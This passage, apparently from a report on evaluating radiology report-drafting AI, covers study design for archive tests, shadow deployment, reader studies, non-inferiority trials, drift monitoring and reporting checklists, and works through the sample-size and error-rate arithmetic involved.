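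The company should freeze the product before any study whose result it wants to rely on. The freeze should cover the model version, prompt, image size, text-generation settings and template-filling software, since a change to any of them can change the drafts. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, accept changes during small early studies if researchers make them safely and report them. During a comparative trial, changes outside the protocol make the result hard or impossible to interpret. The company could therefore repair faults during shadow deployment, rerun the archive test if a repair affects the text, and allow no changes after that.

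Suh, Jeong and Ueda (2026) found in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* that radiology researchers often left out the model version and the date they used it. Without these details, a hospital cannot tell whether the study tested the product on sale.

A study also needs to define its endpoint in writing before anyone sees the results. In the Seoul comparison, Lim and colleagues used two rules for counting a report as acceptable. The looser rule allowed minor edits, and the stricter one allowed none. Under the stricter rule, the radiologists' score fell from 74.3% to 43.5% and AIRead's from 84.5% to 58.2%. MedGemma trailed the radiologists by 2.9 percentage points under the looser rule and by 0.6 under the stricter one, and MAIRA-2 and MedVersa swapped places in the ranking. A company that chose its rule after seeing the results could pick whichever made its model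 look better.

Published figures can also change between versions of a paper. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), an earlier version of the paper on the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, gives the time saved per report as 39 seconds (21.5%), while the final version gives 27 seconds (18.3%). There may be a good reason, such as additional patients, but outsiders can check this only if the researchers published the endpoint and the planned number of patients beforehand.

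Studies should compare a model's reports with radiologists' own, because even radiologists' reports are not always judged acceptable. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a 2025 evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology in which 113 participants judged reports on 117 cases. They found 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's drafts and 79.6% of the radiologists' reports acceptable, so both would have failed a 90% pass mark. The radiologists' reports should not also serve as the answer key, so a separate panel has to decide what each X-ray showed, using later CT scans where they exist, and then mark the model and the radiologists by the same rules.

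### Testing on the hospital's own archive

A random sample of a thousand or so past X-rays can show how often the drafts contain any serious error. Rare emergencies need far more. If a dangerous finding appears in 0.5% of X-rays, the team has to take 20,000 consecutive X-rays to get about 100 examples. If the model catches 90 of the 100, the margin of error on its sensitivity is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} \approx 0.06$$

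or about six percentage points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 84% and 96%. If 25 of the 100 examples came from portable machines, the margin for those patients would be 12 points, and a serious weakness in people too ill to leave their beds could go unnoticed. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases.

Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where Sridharan and colleagues ran their study, reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year, so it takes 20,000 in about seven weeks. A hospital that takes 10,000 a year would need two years of its archive to reach that number. Searching old reports for the finding's name would be a quicker way to collect 100 positive cases, but it would return only cases that a radiologist noticed. The test could then not show whether the model catches cases that radiologists miss, which is one of the main reasons to buy it.

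Some errors should almost never happen, such as a draft that puts a large pneumothorax on the wrong side. For these the useful calculation starts from a clean record. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* reports in a row without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

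If the team finds no such error in 3,000 reports, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. For a hospital group that reads 100,000 X-rays a year, that could still mean up to about 100 wrong-sided drafts. If the team finds one error in the 3,000, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the team would need to check about 4,700 reports in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

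The model may also write something different each time it receives the same image, because the software usually picks words partly at random. If it mentions a particular nodule in 80% of runs, a single run would probably suggest that it reliably finds the nodule, but the chance that five runs all mention it is only 33%. The team should therefore run the model five times on each of a few hundred X-rays and count how often a serious finding appears in some drafts and not in others.

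The main result should come from the first draft, because a radiologist gets only one draft. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of a serious error, a researcher who keeps the best of five will almost never record such an error. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) asks authors to disclose how many attempts they made and how they chose the output.

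### Running the model in shadow

During the shadow deployment, second readers grade 1,000 of the model's drafts by the same rules as in the archive test. With 1,000 drafts in each study and an error rate near 5%, chance alone could produce a difference of about two percentage points, so the team could be confident only of a larger drop in performance. These samples are large enough to show whether the model performs much worse on new patients than it did in the archive test.

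The main endpoint is the share of eligible X-rays for which a usable draft was ready when the radiologist opened the case. The total has to include X-rays that never reached the model, those with the wrong label, and those taken while the server was down. Sridharan and colleagues excluded cases affected by system downtime, which was reasonable for a study of reporting speed but hid how often the system failed. The American College of Radiology recommends tracking delays, processing failures and routing failures as separate measures of performance.

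For latency, the team should report the median and the times by which 95% and 99% of drafts had arrived. It should also log the time and length of each outage. Four weeks is long enough to measure typical delays but not outages. If a serious outage happens every three months on average, a four-week study has an almost 75% chance of including none.

Hiding the drafts raises an ethical problem, since some will describe an emergency missing from the signed report. A radiologist on the study team should review such cases every day and phone the ward when the draft is right. The researchers should count the few patients whose care changes as a result, because they are the first sign of whether drafts could help.

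### A reader study with planted errors

A larger study could build on the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, which was too small to show whether readers catch planted errors. It could plant real mistakes that the product made in shadow deployment, instead of asking GPT-4 to invent them. Experts should first confirm that each mistake could change a patient's care, since radiologists in *RadMatch* judged most of the planted hallucinations harmless.

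How many readers the study needs depends on the catch rate it has to prove. Under the assumptions used earlier, radiologists must catch 64% of serious errors for drafts to break even. If they really catch 75%, the study needs about 110 independent encounters with a faulty draft to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 64%. But 20 encounters by one radiologist are not independent, because a careful reader will catch most of the errors and a trusting one few. Statisticians multiply the sample by a factor called the design effect:

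$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of faulty drafts each reader gets, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between readers. With 20 faulty drafts each and a ρ of 0.1, *D* is 2.9, so the study needs about 320 encounters and 16 readers. Without the correction, six readers would seem enough. The calculation does not account for some errors being harder to spot than others, so readers should not all get the same set.

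The share of faulty drafts is a compromise between realism and workload. If half are faulty, each reader has to report only 40 X-rays with drafts, but readers will soon distrust the drafts and check them more carefully than they would at work. If one in ten is faulty, each reader has to report 200 X-rays with drafts and the same number without. At two minutes each, the 200 with drafts alone would take nearly seven hours.

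Each radiologist should work both with and without drafts, in random order. In *Astra* (2026), a study of a model that drafts CT reports, radiologists reported half the scans with drafts and half without, waited two weeks and then swapped. Practice then helps both conditions equally, unlike in the Singapore study, where the session with AI always came second. The wait stops readers from remembering the scans, and Singapore's four weeks is safer. In *Astra*, one senior radiologist for each part of the body scored the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. With a single scorer, it is impossible to tell how much the scores reflect that person's taste.

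Readers would also miss some findings without a draft. When a draft omits a nodule and the reader signs it, the draft caused the miss only if the reader would have found the nodule alone. The team can estimate how often that is true from reports written without drafts on the same X-rays.

If the catch rate could still be below break-even, the company should change the product before it reaches patients, for example by hiding the draft until the radiologist has looked at the image. A good result would justify a live trial, though it could not show whether readers will still check carefully six months later.

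### Choosing a margin for the live trial

In a live trial, drafts should save time without making signed reports worse. The researchers therefore need a non-inferiority margin, as in the M4CXR trial, but this one limits the increase in serious errors in signed reports. The number of reports needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where *p* is the expected error rate in both groups and δ is the margin. The 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance of passing a tool that is worse by the full margin. The 0.84 gives a tool that is truly as good an 80% chance of passing. If 4% of signed reports contain a serious error, the margin has these effects:

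| Margin | Reports needed in each group | Extra serious errors it could allow per 100,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | about 24,000 | 500 |
| 1 percentage point | about 6,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 percentage points | about 1,500 | 2,000 |

The two-point margin will tempt companies because it needs only 1,500 reports per group, but a tool could pass even if it raised serious errors by half, from 4% to 6%. Clinicians and patients should choose the margin by deciding how many extra errors they would accept for a shorter wait, and the trial's budget should be based on that choice.

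A carelessly run trial is more likely to pass a bad tool. If drafts add two percentage points to the error rate but half the radiologists assigned to use them ignore them, the measured difference shrinks to about one point. Researchers should therefore report the result both for everyone as assigned and for those who actually used the drafts. People who choose to use a tool may differ from those who don't, which can bias the second comparison, but passing both is stronger evidence than passing either alone.

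### Randomising radiologists, shifts or hospitals

Providing AI-drafted reports for a random half of X-rays is efficient, but radiologists who switch between using drafts and dictating within an hour may carry over habits from the drafts to the reports they dictate. This design also can't show whether patients get results sooner, because X-rays with and without drafts wait in the same queue.

Randomising by radiologist avoids switching but needs a lot of radiologists. If the intraclass correlation for serious errors is 0.01, one radiologist's reports provide no more information than 100 independent reports, however many he or she signs. The 6,000 reports that a one-point margin requires would then take more than 60 radiologists in each group. The problem is probably worse for reporting time, because some radiologists work faster than others. *From Bench to Bedside* gives the 39-second saving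 a confidence interval of 38.2 to 39.8 seconds, though each group had only ten radiologists. If radiologists' average times varied with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, two groups of ten could differ by 26 seconds by chance, and a realistic range for the saving would be about 13 to 65 seconds.

Randomising by shift is probably the best choice for a single hospital group. Each radiologist works some shifts with drafts and some without, so fast and slow workers appear on both sides. With 50 X-rays per shift and an intraclass correlation of 0.01 between reports in the same shift, the design effect is 1.49, so the trial needs about 9,000 reports on each side, or 180 shifts with drafts and 180 without. Twenty radiologists could cover these in 18 shifts each.

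Randomising whole hospitals makes sense when the model's draft reports change things outside the reading room, such as how many radiologists the hospital schedules or when emergency doctors discharge patients. All the hospitals can get the drafts eventually, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. One unusual site can easily skew a trial of six or eight hospitals, so this design suits a national health service better than a single company.

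### Measuring time and errors in the live trial

Studies should time the radiologist from opening the exam to signing the report, so that the measurement includes reading the draft, checking it against the image and editing it. If a senior doctor revises the report before release, that time should count too. Studies should also separately measure the time from the X-ray to the signed report, which is closer to what the patient experiences.

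X-rays whose draft arrived late or not at all have to stay in the draft group. Suppose drafts arrive in time for 95% of X-rays and save 27 seconds each, and the radiologist loses 30 seconds looking for the missing draft on the other 5%. The average saving is

$$0.95 \times 27 - 0.05 \times 30 \approx 24 \text{ seconds}$$

If the researchers excluded the outages, they would report 27 seconds. The gap would be wider if the software were less reliable or if it took longer to find each missing draft.

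To count errors, two radiologists should grade each signed report without knowing whether a model drafted it, and a third should settle disagreements. The graders should look at the image and note their own findings before they read the report. Software should put all reports into the same layout before grading, because a model's stock phrases would reveal which group a report came from.

A safety board outside the company should review the errors during the trial. Testing for a difference five times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, so the board needs a stricter threshold for each early look. The trial should pause at once if a draft enters the wrong patient's record. It should not stop early for a clear time saving, which will show up long before there are enough reports to judge safety.

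### Detecting a fall in performance

After launch, the most reliable check is an independent second reading of a random sample of X-rays, but it detects problems slowly. At a practice that reads 100,000 X-rays a year, a 1% sample is about 83 a month, and at a 5% error rate about four of the sampled draft reports will contain a serious error. A sensible threshold for raising an alarm is a monthly count more than three standard deviations above normal, which here is 11 or more.

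If the error rate doubles, the expected monthly count rises to about eight, but the count would reach the alarm threshold of 11 in only about one month in five. The practice would take four or five months on average to notice, and in that time the model would produce roughly 1,900 more seriously wrong drafts than before. With a 3% sample, the chance of an alarm in any month rises to about 60%, and the practice would usually notice within two months. Checking 3% of drafts takes 100 hours of a radiologist's time a year, or about $25,000 at the $250 an hour assumed earlier.

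A running total, known as a CUSUM chart, can also speed up detection. Each month, the practice adds the number of errors minus a reference level, such as six, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Several slightly bad months can then trigger an alarm even if no single month would. With the 1% sample, this would cut the average delay to between three and four months.

Software can monitor the drafts at almost no cost. If 20% of drafts normally mention an effusion, a month with 8,300 drafts should contain about 1,660 that do, give or take 75. A fall to 18% would lower the count by 166, which is far too much to be chance. But the count can't show whether the model or the patients changed, since pneumonia and effusions are more common in winter. A shift in the count is therefore a reason to do more second readings, which are still needed to check the model.

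Hospitals should retest a model after certain events without waiting for an alarm. The American College of Radiology lists new scanners or software that feed the model, changes in imaging protocols, and shifts in the patient population, such as after a hospital buys a clinic. If performance has fallen, the College suggests telling the vendor, auditing cases to find the cause, and going back to the earlier version or suspending the tool if patients are at risk. The hospital should then monitor the repaired tool before restoring it fully.

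Radiologists could also report bad drafts. According to Medical Device Network, researchers in Dresden and Oxford proposed in 2025 that digital health tools should have mandatory feedback forms built into their screens. These forms would collect the errors that radiologists notice, and might help with the College's complaint that radiologists seldom report a bad result, but they would not find errors that radiologists miss and sign off on.

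### Checking an automated judge

The second readings are expensive, so companies want a language model to grade the drafts. Researchers have to test that model as carefully as the product that writes the drafts.

Agreement with clinicians is a misleading test if serious errors are rare. When 5% of reports contain one, an automated judge that passes every report is right 95% of the time, which is close to Innolitics's proposed target. Studies should measure the share of bad reports the judge flags and the share of good reports it flags by mistake, separately for each kind of error. *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation* lists 12 error types with a clinical risk level for each, which human graders and the judge could both use.

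With both rates, the team can correct the judge's count:

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

In the earlier example, the judge flagged 9.5% of drafts, with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The formula gives the correct error rate, (9.5 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 5%. But if the false alarm rate is 7%, the same 9.5% implies a true error rate of 2.8%. People have to grade about 1,800 error-free reports to know the false alarm rate to within one percentage point, so the judge doesn't save much human work until a company has many thousands of drafts to grade.

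Several clinicians should grade the same reports independently, because the AI judge can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other. These reports must not include any that the company used to write the judge's instructions. In a randomised trial, the team should also check the judge separately on reports written with and without AI drafts, in case it grades text from another model more leniently. The team should use the same version of the judge throughout, because an update to it could look like a change in the product.

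Filtering out small edits before an automatic comparison of draft and final reports can hide serious errors. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) started with 35,755 pairs of breast imaging reports, each with a resident's draft and the senior doctor's final version. The researchers dropped pairs that differed by 50 or fewer single-character edits, then used GPT-4o to find discrepancies in the rest. This is a sensible way to skip trivial corrections when teaching residents, but it would be dangerous for safety monitoring, since changing "left" to "right" takes four edits and deleting "no" and the space after it takes three.

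### What researchers should report

Expert panels have written separate checklists for different kinds of study. The archive test falls under STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic test studies. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should state the intended sample size, whether they chose cut-offs in advance, and whether the disease is as common in the test data as in the intended patients.

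Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) wrote *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, which covers language models in general. They ask researchers to report the model's version and last training date, the prompts and settings, the human graders' qualifications and agreement with each other, and the relation between automatic scores and human judgement. They also ask for some measure of the computing needed, such as the time per output.

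DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, applies to small early studies in which the software can affect real care, so it would suit a short live pilot before the randomised trial but not shadow deployment. It treats the clinicians as study participants. Study reports describe the clinicians' training, how often they used the software and disagreed with it, how their performance changed with experience, and any malfunctions. A comparison group is optional because these studies are usually too small to prove a benefit. The panel left out an item on clinicians' trust in the software because there was no accepted way to measure it, although trust may largely determine how well clinicians check the drafts.

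*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI; Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. The new items cover the software's version, how poor or missing images were handled, how the software's output contributed to decisions, and what errors it made. The standard checklist already covers sample size, stopping rules and blinding.

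All these panels except TRIPOD-LLM's wrote largely with older AI in mind. The newest general guideline, REFINE, was published online in February 2026 and covers models that take images as well as text. Mese and colleagues list 44 items, including whether the model could have seen the test cases in training, whether results changed between versions, and which clinical uses the study's authors advise against. They suggest that a randomised trial of a language model should follow CONSORT-AI for the trial and REFINE for the model. They didn't test the REFINE checklist with outside users before releasing it. *Guidelines for Reporting Studies on Large Language Models in Radiology* (Kottlors, Iuga and colleagues, 2026) has 32 items and overlaps with REFINE.

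Checklists make weak studies easier to recognise, but they don't prevent them. Researchers can comply with CONSORT-AI without an error analysis if they explain why they skipped it. They can also comply with three readers if they explain how they chose the sample size.

### The cost, and what can wait until after sale

This programme would be expensive. If two radiologists each grade all 18,000 reports from the live trial at two minutes per report, they need 1,200 hours, which costs $300,000 at $250 an hour. The reader study adds about $53,000 for 16 radiologists who report 400 X-rays each. Software, study staff and the second readings in the archive test and shadow deployment would add more, and the whole programme would probably take more than a year. A start-up might not survive the expense and delay, and a small hospital couldn't attempt the programme.

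Most of these costs arise only once per product, though. The developer could pay for the reader study and the live trial at a few hospitals, and every other hospital would then need only a small archive test, a few weeks of shadow deployment and some second readings. Adjudication could also cost about half as much if one radiologist graded every report and a colleague graded only the suspected errors and a random sample of the rest.

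Postmarket data can answer some of these questions, and for very rare findings nothing else will work. A finding present in one X-ray in 10,000 needs a million X-rays to yield 100 examples. Fifty practices that each read 100,000 a year would together see that many in about ten weeks. Nobody can reread a million X-rays, so missed cases have to be identified from later scans and diagnoses in patients' records. The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, compares AI results with radiologists' reports and with national data, but in December 2025 the College wrote that it was still planning to link the registry to hospitals' electronic records. The College also wants the FDA to count participation in such a registry towards a manufacturer's monitoring duties. For findings this rare, that would be reasonable, provided that the registry has the link to hospital records.

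The reader study must be done before the tool is sold, because once every radiologist in a hospital uses drafts, there are no reports written without them to compare error rates against. After launch, hospitals could keep a comparison group by randomly choosing about 5% of shifts to run without drafts. The software would record reporting times for both groups at no extra cost, but measuring serious errors would still require second readings. Those shifts would also give radiologists regular practice at reporting without the tool, which they will need when it fails.
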